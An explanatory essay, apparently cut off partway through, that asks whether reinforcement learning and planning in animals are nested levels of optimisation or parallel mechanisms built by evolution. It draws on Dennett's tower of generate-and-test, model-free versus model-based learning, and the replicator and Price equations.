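# Are reinforcement learning and planning separate levels of optimisation in animals, or two mechanisms of one kind?

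## The question and the terms it needs

Animals inherit some of their behaviour, learn some of it from reward, and work some of it out in advance. A single rat can show all three in how it gets food. On its first day, the pup finds a nipple and sucks without practice. Some weeks later, in a laboratory box, it presses a lever and gets a food pellet, and over the following days it presses more and more often. Later, it runs through a familiar maze, finds the usual passage shut, and immediately turns into a longer one that it has explored but never needed.

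Natural selection produced the sucking. Pups that sucked lived to breed while the others died, so the genes behind sucking spread. The lever pressing comes from reinforcement, learning in which an action becomes more or less likely because of the reward or punishment that followed it (psychologists also call it operant or instrumental conditioning). The turn in the maze comes from planning. The rat uses a world model, its stored knowledge of which states follow which actions, to forecast where each passage leads and score the results. A wider term, selection by consequences, covers both the sucking and the lever pressing, because in each case variants that had good results, whether genes or actions, become more common.

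Each process has a criterion, meaning what it in fact favours. For evolution the criterion is reproduction, for reinforcement it is reward, and for planning it is the value of the forecast outcomes. People describe all three as optimisation because each pushes behaviour towards a higher score on its criterion. On one view, the three are nested levels, each of which builds and trains the next. On another, reinforcement and planning are two local rules that work side by side in a brain that evolution built. Both views put evolution first, but they differ on how reinforcement and planning are related.

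### Two senses of "consequentialist"

Writers on this question often call a process "consequentialist", meaning either that past results shaped it or that it chooses by forecasting results. Neither sense refers to the moral theory of that name.

*Consequentialist cognition*, an article on Arbital, a reference site for AI theory, reserves "consequentialist" for a system that does X because it predicts that X will lead to an outcome it prefers. A chess program that searches far ahead is an example. The article uses "pseudoconsequentialist" for a process that selects behaviour by its past results, without predicting future ones. Natural selection produced spiders that weave webs because webs catch prey, yet it has no model of webs or flies. It kept the DNA that had built spiders that reproduced. The difference between the two kinds shows when the environment changes. Natural selection did not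 react when humans began using birth control, and human DNA still reflects what helped our ancestors reproduce. On Arbital's account, a rat that has learned a maze may also be pseudoconsequentialist. It may just repeat a series of turns that led to pellets last time, which works as long as the maze stays the same.

A rat that plans and a rat that repeats past actions can behave identically until their circumstances change. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a published chatroom conversation with the blogger Scott Alexander, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests that one outward sign of forecasting is that a system reaches much the same end from different starting points. He says a blender that blends apples well does not have the goal of blending apples, but he would start to think it did if it pushed itself off the counter and got hold of apples in one house after another.

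The two senses also differ in how much computation they require. *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves*, a post by the pseudonymous writer DragonGod, points out that an outer selection process doesn't have to compute its evaluations, because it waits for the actual consequences. A planner has to model the expected consequences of many possible futures, and chaos limits how far ahead anyone can do that. A child who protected her toes for the sake of her future fertility would have to work out how stubbing one would affect it, whereas pain leads her to protect them without that calculation. The post therefore concludes that most human thinking cannot consist of choosing actions by forecasting their consequences, because people lack the time and computing power.

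The line between reinforcement learning and planning is less sharp than the terms suggest. A learner that stores how much reward usually follows a situation or action holds a kind of prediction, though it has no record of which reward will come or what steps will lead to it.

### The two calculations

Computer scientists have defined reinforcement learning and planning mathematically. They describe the environment as a set of states, with a probability of moving from each state to each other state (which may depend on the action taken) and rewards available in the states. The value of an action in a given state is the sum of future rewards expected after taking it. In *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, the neuroscientists Drummond and Niv explain in words two ways of arriving at that value.

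Model-free learning, the computational version of reinforcement, stores a number Q(s, a) for action a in state s. The animal acts, receives a reward r and finds itself in a new state s′. It then computes a prediction error, the difference between what came and what it expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)

V(s′) is the value that the animal already has on file for the new state, that is, the reward it expects from there onwards. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The animal then corrects the stored number by a fraction α of the error, where α is the learning rate:

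Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

If things went better than expected the value rises, and if they went worse it falls. The world model plays no part.

Planning gets a value for the same action by looking forward through the world model:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over every possible next state s′. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability, according to the model, that action a leads to s′, and R(s′) is the worth of what the animal would find there. To get V(s′), the planner repeats the calculation from s′, continuing step by step until it reaches the end of the path or runs out of time. It does this for each available action and takes the one with the highest value. Planning also requires learning, but the animal uses experience to learn which state follows which and the rewards in each, and these make up the model.

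An invented example shows how differently the two methods can behave. Suppose the left passage of a maze leads to a large pellet, worth 1, on eight runs out of ten and otherwise to nothing, while the right passage always leads to a small pellet worth 0.5. After long training, both methods value the left passage at about 0.8 and the right at 0.5, so the rat goes left. The experimenter then permanently walls off the large pellet and lets the rat see the wall before its next run. In the planner's model, the probability of reaching the large pellet drops to zero, and so does the value of going left, so the rat goes right on that run. A model-free learner with a learning rate of 0.1 learns nothing from seeing the wall, because it has not yet had a prediction error in the left passage. Each time it runs left and finds nothing, the stored value falls by a tenth of its current value, from 0.8 to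 0.72, 0.65, 0.58, 0.52 and then 0.47, so the rat makes five unrewarded runs before it prefers the right passage.

Drummond and Niv use the example of someone who hears that the road home is blocked. They explain that a model-free learner could not adjust its stored value to reflect this news, because the value is a total and the learner never kept the separate parts, so it cannot subtract the one that has changed.

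Planning takes more computation than model-free learning. With three options at each of ten steps, a planner has 59,049 sequences to consider, whereas a model-free learner looks up the largest of three numbers. The planner can stop early or skip branches, at the risk of error. Drummond and Niv therefore expect a brain that uses both methods well to give each of them a role. The two methods also agree once the environment has been stable for long enough, so the experiments on rats and people have to change something, or build chance into the task, to tell which method an animal is using.

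In computing, reinforcement learning is the problem of learning to act so as to collect reward, and planning is one way to solve it. Drummond and Niv accordingly write of "model-based" and "model-free" reinforcement learning as two branches of one subject. Under this definition, reinforcement learning includes planning, so it makes little sense to ask whether the two are separate levels. The dispute is real only if "reinforcement" means the model-free kind, as it does from here on.

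### The nested view

Alexander states the nested view compactly in *Willpower, Human and Machine*. He writes that for a long time evolution worked mechanically, putting in behaviours such as growing towards the light. As animals became more complicated, evolution gave them drives like hunger, and they found ways to satisfy those drives in whatever situation they were in. Alexander's own hunger comes from evolution, for example, but he worked out for himself that he could satisfy it by opening the fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese. He grants that the distinction between instincts and planning is probably messier in real life, with many sub-levels, but keeps the idea of drives "getting implemented at different levels of consequentialism".

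The philosopher Daniel Dennett had earlier described a similar picture, with evolution, reinforcement and planning as floors of one tower. AI researchers have a related worry about learned optimisers, systems that training produces and that then pursue goals of their own.

Alexander contrasts two things that evolution can produce, instincts and planning. Reinforcement enters in his account of willpower, where a planning module competes with the instincts, and the winner depends partly on hard-coded rules and partly on which side has been reinforced more in the past. He says that he does not know how true this account is. It is narrower than the full nested view that people might take from it, in which evolution builds reinforcement and reinforcement then builds or trains the planner. He comes closest to that view when he speculates that training an AI first produces reflexes, that some of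 these combine into a planning module, and that with more training the system learns when to let the module decide.

The link from evolution to learning has the better arguments behind it. Alexander and Yudkowsky discuss why animals have many specific likes and dislikes instead of a single desire to leave descendants. Yudkowsky argues that a mutation can fairly easily make an animal dislike rotten food, but that it is much harder to produce an animal that wants descendants and is born knowing how eating rotten food would leave it with fewer. He also points out that the human genome has 3 billion base pairs, each with four possibilities, which comes to 750 megabytes. If 90 per cent of that is junk, and a tenth of the rest concerns the wiring of the brain, about 7.5 megabytes are left to specify a brain with 100 trillion synapses. Both percentages are guesses, but even if they were off by a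 factor of a hundred, most of what an adult brain contains would still have to come from learning during its life.

None of this is evidence about whether reinforcement trains planning, because a genome too small to specify the adult brain could still encode either one learning rule or several.

### The co-equal view

That last possibility is the core of the rival view, that evolution produced both processes and neither trains the other. No single author seems to state this view in full, either among those who replied to Alexander or among the neuroscientists, so it has to be pieced together.

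A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* thinks that Yudkowsky's 7.5 megabytes of genome hold several learning algorithms with matching inference algorithms, network architectures, a reward function, and miscellaneous items such as reflexes and the control of heart rate. On this view, the genome directly specifies more than one learning rule. The commenter does not list planning among these contents, and leaves open whether one of the algorithms might train another.

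The other part comes from Drummond and Niv, the nearest thing the view has to a scientific source. They describe two "largely parallel" circuits between the cortex and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. One circuit supports habits and model-free learning, and the other supports planning. If an experimenter damages or silences one, behaviour relies on the other. Drummond and Niv make no claim about where the circuits came from. They also do not say that the two are independent, and the circuits are connected to each other. A planner may also use values from the model-free store, much as a chess player thinks a few moves ahead and then judges the position by feel. This falls short of training, because the values enter the planner's calculations without changing how it plans, but it is more contact than "side by side" suggests.

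Alexander's own earlier post, *Toward A Bayesian Theory Of Willpower*, also describes competition rather than a hierarchy of levels. In it, the basal ganglia weigh the evidence for competing tasks.

### Four tests

Three terms need fixed definitions before the evidence can support either side. Two processes are nested when one builds, trains or tunes the other. They are co-equal when a third process built both and neither trains the other. They are distinct when one keeps working after the other is changed or removed. The four tests below are this report's own, and no one in the dispute has proposed them as a set.

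1. Training: does one process train the other?
2. Speed: do the two run at different speeds?
3. Criterion: can what they favour come apart?
4. Removal: can one go while the other carries on?

Only the training test bears directly on nesting. It has to cover both directions, because a planner could also train the stored values by supplying imagined practice.

Speed is weaker evidence of nesting. An outer process has to be slower than the one it trains. Evolution easily meets this condition, since Yudkowsky estimates that even a fairly good mutation takes hundreds or thousands of generations to spread. Reinforcement learning and planning differ in speed both when learning and when choosing. Model-free learning needs many trials but then chooses almost instantly, while planning can use a new fact at once but takes longer over each choice. Two rules at the same level with different algorithms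 would also differ this way, so a difference in speed is necessary for nesting but doesn't prove it.

Two mechanisms can disagree over a choice and still share a criterion, so the criterion test needs more than a disagreement. When the rat runs left five times in the walled-off maze, its stored value and its forecast disagree, but both are estimates of future reward, and five bad runs bring them into line. Alexander's example of the sex drive is different. The drive served reproduction well until there were contraceptives, and knowing what it is for does not make him want to fill hundreds of sperm banks, so more information does not close the gap. However, *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* adds a complication in a footnote: a model-free learner that always takes the action with the highest stored value is best described as optimising the stored value, not the reward it approximates.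 On that description, reinforcement in an animal already has two criteria, one for correcting the stored values and one for acting on them.

If either of two processes can be removed without stopping the other, the two are distinct, but they may still be nested, meaning that one produced the other. Evolution and reinforcement learning are both distinct and nested. A caged rat that never breeds still learns from reward, and a species that lost the ability to learn from reward would still be subject to natural selection, yet evolution produced that ability. Smell and hearing are distinct but not nested, because an animal can lose either one and neither produced the other. Two processes could also be nested without being distinct. If reward had trained a single network until it could plan, and the same synapses supported both reward learning and planning, no lesion could remove one and spare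 the other.

The timing of the removal matters for the same reason. When an experimenter damages the habit circuit of a trained adult rat and the rat still plans, the result shows that planning does not need the habit circuit at that stage. It leaves open whether planning needed reinforcement to develop. Testing that would require blocking reinforcement before the animal had learned to plan and seeing whether planning still appeared.

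## Dennett's proposal that evolution, reinforcement and planning repeat one process

Daniel Dennett described evolution, reinforcement and planning as floors of one tower and argued that all three work the same way. In each, one process produces variants and another keeps those that pass a test. He took much of this idea from psychologists who had already compared learning from reward with natural selection.

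### The law of effect, Skinner and Campbell

The comparison starts with the American psychologist Edward Thorndike's 1905 law of effect, which states that animals repeat actions that succeed and abandon those that fail. Dennett sees this law as trial and error within a single lifetime, as Godfrey-Smith (2025) explains in *Towers and Trees*.

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner built his psychology on the law, under the name of operant conditioning, and later compared it with evolution. *Selection by Consequences* (Skinner, 1981) describes three kinds of selection, none of which is planning. Natural selection shapes species, operant conditioning shapes the behaviour of individuals, and a third kind shapes cultures, whose practices last because they help the group that follows them. Skinner held that only past consequences play a part in selection, so no action is done for the sake of its future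 results. In his view, rewards change people so that they behave differently. He denied that people store information about past rewards and consult it when they choose, which leaves no room for a world model.

Skinner thought that evolution had produced reinforcement. For operant conditioning to work, animals also had to evolve a susceptibility to certain rewards and some behaviour that was not tied to particular stimuli. An animal that eats a food by instinct doesn't need to find it rewarding. Once food is a reward, though, the animal can learn new ways of getting it, and people eventually learned to grow it. The same susceptibility leads animals to eat unhealthy food and have sex that produces no offspring, so reinforcement can strengthen behaviour that natural selection does not favour.

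Evolution and reinforcement sometimes favour the same behaviour. Ducklings inherit a tendency to move towards large moving objects, and they also find it rewarding to be near such an object. Either would keep a duckling close to its mother. But Skinner warned that similar behaviour does not show that the same mechanism produced it. Animals may defend a territory because their ancestors survived by doing so or because they have been rewarded for it themselves, and people may do it because their culture encourages it.

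In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell included thought in the scheme, proposing that new knowledge requires blind variation and selective retention. Principia Cybernetica Web, a site on cybernetics and systems theory, summarises how this works. At the lowest level, trials are blind, meaning that nothing in the process that generates them indicates which will succeed. The environment eliminates the bad ones, and those that survive are a kind of knowledge, which can then select among later trials before the environment does. Campbell called this internal substitute for the environment a vicarious selector. For example, a mouse can reject bad meat by its smell instead of eating it and falling ill. Selectors can themselves vary and undergo selection, which produces a nested hierarchy.

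Campbell claimed that the process is fundamental to "all genuine increases in knowledge". Cziko, who quotes him in *Without Miracles*, worries that a claim this broad may be true simply by definition. Similarly, the psychologist Dean Simonton writes in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2013) that more than half a century of argument about the theory had settled nothing, perhaps because neither side had properly defined "creativity" or "blindness".

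Campbell's hierarchy is fully nested, since outer selectors shape inner ones. However, the general scheme allows the outer selector that shaped thought to be either reward or natural selection acting directly.

### Dennett's argument, premise by premise

Dennett (1975), in *Why the Law of Effect will not Go Away*, went further than Skinner by arguing that any adequate psychology must include some version of Thorndike's law. He reprinted the paper in *Brainstorms* (1978). The argument runs roughly as follows:

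1. Psychologists have to explain intelligence, so they may not assume it. An economist can explain a price by assuming buyers and sellers who know what they want, but someone still has to explain how there come to be creatures like that. Elsewhere in *Brainstorms*, Dennett borrows an example from Skinner, a television cartoon in which a little man inside the brain sees flashes on a screen when the finger is pricked, and pulls a lever. To explain the little man's behaviour would take another film, and then another.
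2. Selection explains good design without assuming intelligence. Natural selection needs only inherited variation and unequal survival. The law of effect is similar: an animal starts with many more or less arbitrary links between situations and responses, and reinforcers make some of them more likely to recur while the others die out.
3. Learning gives a system a new design, and the information in that design must come from somewhere. If a programmer put it there, the system did not redesign itself. If the old design already guaranteed the new one, the real work happened earlier.
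4. In genuine learning, then, something arbitrary contributes to the new design, such as a random change or a chance event.
5. Arbitrary contributions will improve a system more often than chance only if the system can reject the bad ones, using information that it already has.

Dennett concludes that all genuine learning involves generating candidates and testing them. He includes invention, which he counts as a special sort of learning.

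Dennett knew that the behaviourists had not explained all learning by the law of effect. To save the law, they had invented rewards whenever they needed them, such as the satisfaction of a "curiosity drive" in rats that learned a maze without being fed. Dennett kept the law but proposed that actions could be tested in an "inner environment", some part of the brain that gives feedback on possible actions before the animal performs them. He quoted the philosopher Karl Popper's remark that such an arrangement "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Mutations would produce many kinds of inner environment, most of them useless or harmful, but a few would happen to favour actions that also worked in the outside world. Animals with these would learn faster and more safely than animals that had to try everything.

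The third premise is the weakest part of the argument because it depends so much on how Dennett defines learning. By his definition, a program that works out the right answer by a fixed procedure, even a clever one, has not learned anything, and neither has a system that someone rewires from outside. Excluding these cases makes it less surprising that the rest involve selection. Cziko's worry about Campbell also applies here.

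Dennett also appealed to AI research, arguing that because AI researchers may use any method that works, a feature that no learning program can do without would be necessary for all learning. In a common type of program, called generate-and-test, one part proposed solutions and another accepted or rejected them. Notes in the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, preserved on SAILDART, an archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory, contain the objection that there are other methods. One is to divide a problem into smaller ones. Another is to match patterns, although according to the notes this may be a sophisticated form of generate-and-test. The notes describe Dennett's random element as "unnecessary and useless".

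The objection about randomness has some merit when applied to planning. A rat choosing between two passages can forecast the outcome of each and take the better one, without any random choice. Dennett could reply that the two options are still arbitrary in his sense, because nobody selected them for being right. That would preserve his claim but leave it with very little content, since any process that compares two options would qualify.

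Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that learning involves selection at one or more levels. Dennett acknowledges that it does not settle where or how often selection occurs. If the generator in someone's head produces unusually good ideas, he writes, an earlier process of selection must explain why, either natural selection (if the talent is innate) or some kind of learning (if it is not). A planner produced by natural selection alone would meet all his conditions, so the argument gives no reason to think that reinforcement comes between evolution and planning.

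### The creatures in the tower

In *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett presents the idea as a "Tower of Generate-and-Test", with a type of creature on each floor. The lowest three floors correspond roughly to evolution, reinforcement and planning.

| Creature | What generates the variants | What tests them | What happens to a bad variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Mutation and recombination of genes | Survival and reproduction in the outside world | The organism dies or leaves fewer descendants |
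| Skinnerian | The animal, by trying different actions | Inborn reinforcers, triggered by what follows each action | The animal repeats the action less often, if it survives |
| Popperian | The brain, by considering possible actions | An inner environment that holds information about the outer one | The animal never performs the action |

The fourth floor is for Gregorian creatures, which Dennett named after the psychologist Richard Gregory. They take tools from their culture, above all words, and these tools improve both their ideas and their tests of those ideas.

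The test on the Skinnerian floor works only because evolution has already set it up. A creature born with its reinforcers reversed, so that it sought injury and avoided food, would soon die. On the Popperian floor, the inner environment must contain accurate information about the world but need not be a copy of it. Dennett compares it to a flight simulator, in which pilots can crash safely, but adds that a book explaining what might happen in the cockpit would also count, even if it taught them less well.

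"Popperian" therefore covers more than planning. A Popperian creature needs only some information that weeds out bad actions beforehand, and this need not be a world model. Dennett's examples include nausea, vertigo and fear. A baby that has just learned to crawl will not venture onto a sheet of glass over a drop, even when its mother calls from the other side, and Dennett takes this aversion to be inborn. If an experimenter injects a rat with a drug that makes it vomit after eating a new food, the rat later avoids food that looks and smells the same. The baby and the rat both reject a possibly dangerous action before taking it, and neither needs to work out a sequence of events to do so.

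### What judges a forecast?

Clatterbuck (2018), in *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions*, asks how Skinnerian creatures evolved into Popperian ones. She finds the earlier step, to Skinnerian creatures, clearer. In Dennett's account of that step, neurons compete to form lasting connections, reward preserves the connections behind successful behaviour, and animals that find the right things rewarding leave more offspring. She could find no comparable account of how Popperian creatures evolved.

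Clatterbuck's main difficulty is with how the model's outputs are tested. A model can predict what the animal will see or feel, and experience can then show which predictions were wrong. But the advantage of being Popperian is that the animal can reject an action without performing it, and then it has no experience to check the prediction against. Dennett can't appeal to a little man in the head who judges the predictions either, because his own first premise rules that out. So Clatterbuck asks, "what is selecting among the outputs of the model?"

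Choosing an accurate model and choosing a good action are separate tasks. A rat may know for certain that the left passage leads to a cat and the right one to cheese. Both forecasts are accurate, so the rat can't use accuracy to choose between the passages. Its choice also depends on R(s′), the worth of what it would find. Once each forecast has a score, no intelligent judge is needed. In *Brainstorms*, Dennett explains that AI programmers divide a task among simpler and simpler components, until one of them only has to pick the larger of two numbers, which a machine can do. To answer Clatterbuck, he still has to explain where the scores come from.

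Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, admits that he "skimped" on how these transitions could have happened, and offers a sketch rather than a tested theory. He suggests that in the earliest Popperian creatures, immediate feelings rank the options, and some anticipated actions have a kind of attractive or repellent "smell".

Dennett uses the vomiting rat as an example of an in-between case. Psychologists call its one-trial learning the Garcia effect, and he places it towards the fast end of a continuum from things animals learn slowly to things they learn at once. He thinks this improvement serves a Popperian purpose, but he calls it "a cheap substitute for a more comprehending model" because the right smell can fool the rat. He adds that people do something similar when they refuse to consider a hypothesis because it "smacks of teleology".

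The sketch removes the need for an inner judge, but it leaves unclear whether the feeling attaches to the action or to its expected result. In the maze with the walled-off pellet, a rat that likes the left passage itself is using a stored, model-free value, and the only new thing is that it pauses to consult its feelings. A rat is planning only if what it likes is the pellet it expects to find there. Dennett's continuum of easier and harder lessons could run from slow to instant learning without the animal ever acquiring a model of what leads to what.

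### Does planning then depend on reinforcement?

If the feelings do attach to forecast results, whether planning depends on reinforcement is first a question of where the feelings come from, and Dennett allows for more than one source. On his account, natural selection supplied the crawling baby's fear, so no reward was involved. The vomiting rat learned from experience, but what it learned looks more like Pavlovian conditioning, in which a new stimulus comes to trigger an inborn response. The rat already had a disgust response to sickness and now has one to the food that came before it. In other cases, past reward is the likely source. A rat might be drawn to a corner where it has often been fed, and if it then plans a route there, reinforcement has supplied one of the scores in its plan. How food itself gets its value is a further question, which experimenters have studied by making rats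 lose their taste for it.

Learning scores through reinforcement is different from acquiring the ability to plan through it. A rat unable from birth to learn by reward would have only inborn scores, perhaps for sweet tastes, warmth and pain, but it might still be able to compare two passages that led to different outcomes of these kinds. If it could not forecast at all, that would be good evidence that reinforcement builds the planner, but Dennett reports no such experiment.

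However, Dennett reports one finding that suggests animals can learn a world model without any obvious reward. In the 1930s and 1940s, behaviourists let rats explore mazes that contained no food or other reward. When they later put something the rats valued in the maze, these rats were much better at finding it than rats that had never been there, because they had learned the layout. The behaviourists replied that exploring had satisfied the rats' curiosity and was therefore rewarding. Dennett calls this reply "manifestly vacuous" as a defence of behaviourism, because it makes every environment with something to learn rewarding. Even so, he thinks that some form of curiosity must drive any powerful learner. The finding does not rule out an inner reward that trains exploration, but it is hard to explain if rats only learn which actions lead to food.

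Dennett once proposed a more direct link between reinforcement and planning. In *Brainstorms*, after describing the inner environment that animals inherit, he adds that a more versatile one could change during an individual's life "as a result of—for starters—operant conditioning", so that the animal would learn how to learn. His reply to Clatterbuck similarly suggests that people can get better with practice at holding off a gut reaction long enough to test an idea. If reward shaped which options an animal considers, or how long it spends on them, reinforcement would be training the planner and the two would be nested. Dennett offers this as a possibility and gives no evidence for it.

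### Shared form, order and containment

The image of a tower conflates three claims that need different kinds of evidence: that evolution, reinforcement and planning have the same form, that they arose in that order, and that each contains the one before it.

People often slide from shared form to a causal connection. *Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process*, a paper on behaviour analysis, keeps the two apart. It describes evolution as the reason why conditioning exists at all, and adds separately that the same type of explanation fits both. One of these could be true without the other. The immune system also produces a large variety of cells and multiplies those that happen to recognise an infection. It has the same form as learning from reward, and natural selection produced both, but neither trains the other. The shared form of reinforcement and planning is equally compatible with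 the nested view and the co-equal view. (Whether reinforcement has the same form as natural selection in a strict mathematical sense is a separate matter.)

Dennett is more cautious about the order of the steps than the image of a tower suggests. He writes in *Kinds of Minds* that the tower's floors almost certainly do not represent clearly separate periods of evolution, and that different lineages probably took the steps in different, overlapping ways. Godfrey-Smith has criticised the tower by comparing living animals. Even if the steps had come in a fixed order, that would not show that one process built the next.

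Containment can mean several things. Dennett calls Skinnerian creatures a subset of Darwinian ones, and treats the higher types as subsets in turn. These are nested groups of animals, which implies that every animal that plans also learns from reward, but not that its reward learning produced its planning. The nineteenth-century psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had made a stronger claim. As Clatterbuck describes it, he thought that higher faculties depend on lower ones, both in evolution and in the growth of the individual, because the lower ones provide the inputs on which the higher ones work. On this view, reinforcement would provide inputs to planning, but would not necessarily build or train it.

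The stronger relation, in which one process builds the other, holds between evolution and reinforcement, because natural selection built the reinforcers. In Dennett's 1975 account, however, mutation, rather than reinforcement, builds planning. Some Skinnerian creatures are born with an inner environment, and those with a useful one survive. They then have two ways of learning what to do, both products of natural selection, and at this stage neither has trained the other. This is the co-equal view, even though it appears within the best-known argument for a tower of levels. The account becomes the nested view only with Dennett's later, more versatile creature, whose inner environment is reshaped by reward during its life.

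## One equation for natural selection and reinforcement

Dennett and Skinner compared natural selection with reinforcement in words. For one simple learning rule, the equation that describes how natural selection changes the shares of variants in a population also describes how reward changes, on average, the probabilities of a learner's actions.

### The replicator equation and Cross's rule

The replicator equation describes a large population made up of several variants. If xᵢ is the share that belongs to variant i, fᵢ is the fitness of that variant and f̄ is the average fitness of the population, then

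dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

The left side is the rate at which the variant's share changes. The share grows if the variant's fitness is above average and shrinks if it is below. The xᵢ on the right makes a rare variant spread slowly at first, because few individuals carry it. A variant with a share of zero stays at zero whatever its fitness, so the equation covers selection but not mutation.

In 1973 the economist John Cross proposed a learning rule that stores only a probability for each action. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. When the learner takes an action and receives a reward r, the probability p of that action rises by r(1 − p), and the probability q of every other action falls by rq. The gain equals the total of the losses, so the probabilities still add up to 1.

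A single trial does not look much like natural selection, since any reward makes the action just taken more likely, even if another action pays better. The likeness appears in the average. To find the expected change in one action's probability, we take the change that would follow each possible choice and weight it by how likely that choice is. If pᵢ is the probability of action i, rᵢ its average reward and r̄ the average reward over all the actions, the result is

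expected change in pᵢ = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

This is the replicator equation with reward in place of fitness.

Suppose that two actions are equally likely, and that the first gives a reward of 0.6 and the second 0.2. The average reward is 0.4, so the first action's probability should rise by 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.1. If the learner tries the first action, its probability rises by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the learner tries the second, the first action's probability falls by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Each case happens half the time, so the average change is (0.3 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.1, the same as before.

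A real learner experiences only one of these cases at a time, and bad luck can mislead it. If it tries the second action three times in a row, that action's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.74, even though the action pays a third as much as the other. Smaller steps reduce the role of luck, because the learner tries both actions many times before its probabilities move far. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that a learning model of this kind converges to the replicator equation as the steps become very small and very frequent. In a working-paper version, they add that this holds only under certain conditions. When those conditions fail, the replicator equation still plays an important part, but there is also a second effect, probability matching (a tendency to choose actions in proportion to how often they pay).

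Börgers and Sarin were studying games, where each player's reward depends on what the others do, and following the equation in a game does not always lead to good results. With fixed payoffs, as in the example above, the learner's average reward rises from 0.4 to 0.44 by the time the first action's probability reaches 0.6. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players might get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, but each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. Two learners who follow the replicator equation end up defecting, and so do two evolving populations. "Optimisation" is therefore a loose word for both reinforcement and natural selection, since each can follow its criterion at every step and still end up scoring lower on it.

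Cross's rule stores no values, unlike the model-free learner that corrects Q(s, a) by a prediction error. A similar result holds for that learner, at least in a single unchanging situation, if it chooses partly at random and favours actions with higher values. Its average behaviour then follows the replicator equation plus a second term, which pulls the probabilities back towards equality and, like mutation, keeps rare actions from disappearing. The fit is approximate because the derivation assumes that the learner updates every value on every trial, whereas the ordinary rule updates only the value of the action taken. A learner that always takes the action with the highest value doesn't fit at all, because its probabilities jump between 0 and 1.

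### Putting forecasts into the equation

The equation works the same way wherever each action's payoff comes from, so an animal with a world model could use forecasts. If the model is accurate, the forecasts in the example are 0.6 and 0.2, and the first action's probability rises by 0.1 before the animal tries either action. If the animal instead finds out that the first action's payoff has fallen to 0, the average forecast drops to 0.1 and the action's probability changes by 0.5 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.05, again before any trial.

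A learner that uses Cross's rule also has an expected change of −0.05, but only once it acts. If it tries the first action and gets no reward, the rule leaves its probabilities unchanged. The first action becomes less likely only when the learner tries the second one and is rewarded. Because the expected change is the same for both animals, the difference between them shows only in when the change happens. This is why experimenters who devalue a food test their rats before the rats can learn from new rewards.

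Putting forecasts through the replicator equation is also an odd way to plan. The planner in the maze takes the passage with the highest forecast value. An animal that shifted its probabilities by 0.05 at a time would eventually make the same choice, perhaps after many rounds of thought, but it would gain nothing over comparing the two forecasts directly. One equation can cover evolution, reinforcement and this slow kind of planning only if it leaves out the source of the payoffs, which is what separates reinforcement from planning.

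### The Price equation

Researchers who wanted a more general comparison turned to an equation that George Price, an American scientist working in London, published in 1970. The replicator equation follows the shares of fixed variants, while Price's equation follows the average of any measurable trait. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it as

Δz̄ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢΔzᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the trait in parent i, and z̄ is its average. The fitness wᵢ is the parent's contribution to the next generation relative to the average parent's, and Δzᵢ is the difference in the trait between its offspring and itself. The first term, selection, is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second, transmission, covers any systematic difference between offspring and their parents.

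Suppose two giraffes reproduce without mating, and one has a neck of 1.8 metres and the other 2.2 metres. The first has one calf and the second has three, so their relative fitnesses are 0.5 and 1.5, and the covariance of fitness with neck length is 0.1. If the calves have the same necks as their parents, the average rises by 10 centimetres, from 2.0 metres to 2.1. If every calf's neck is 2 centimetres shorter than its parent's, the transmission term is −0.02 and the average rises by 8 centimetres. The share of a population that has a variant is a special case of an average trait, as *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* explains. If each individual scores 1 for having the variant and 0 for lacking it, the average score is the share.

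Price's equation follows from its definitions alone, so no observation could contradict it. Critics whom Gardner quotes compare it to a footballer explaining that his team will win "by scoring more goals than the other team". Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. He thinks the equation is useful because it defines selection, but that predicting what a population will do takes a more detailed model. *The Value of Price* similarly concludes that the equation describes evolution without explaining it.

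### What plays the part of fitness in behaviour?

Applying the equation to reinforcement requires deciding what counts as a parent, an offspring and fitness. Baum (2017), in *Selection by consequences, behavioral evolution, and the price equation*, argues that the equation can restate the law of effect precisely or even replace it. In his version, the behaviours in one set of trials are the parents, and those in a later set are the offspring. In the example from *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment*, a pigeon pecks a key and gets food, and the food selects pecking over the other things the pigeon might have done. Pecking is fit in that it makes up more of the pigeon's later behaviour.

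Inheritance is the weak point in the analogy between natural selection and reinforcement. Animals have parents, but it is hard to say which earlier peck was the parent of a later one. Borgstede and Eggert (2021), in *The formal foundation of an evolutionary theory of reinforcement*, avoid the problem by taking the whole animal as the unit. An animal that survives into the next period counts as its own offspring, and its fitness is its chance of surviving. Survival plays the part of inheritance because the animal carries its behaviour into the next period.

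This creates a new difficulty, because an animal has only one fitness at a time, and a covariance needs variation. Borgstede and Eggert therefore replace fitness within the animal's life with something that predicts fitness and does vary from one occasion to the next, such as the amount of food it gets. The result is what they call the covariance-based law of effect:

wΔb = β Cov(p, b) + δ

In this equation b is a behaviour, such as the share of its time that an animal spends at a feeding place, and p is the predictor. β measures how strongly the predictor is associated with fitness across the population, and δ covers every change that does not come from reinforcement. Suppose an animal spends 30 per cent of one session at the feeding place and gets two pellets, then spends 50 per cent of the next session there and gets six. The covariance between share of time and pellets is 0.2. If each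 pellet predicts 0.1 more fitness, an animal of average fitness should increase its mean share of time at the feeding place by 0.02, from 40 to 42 per cent.

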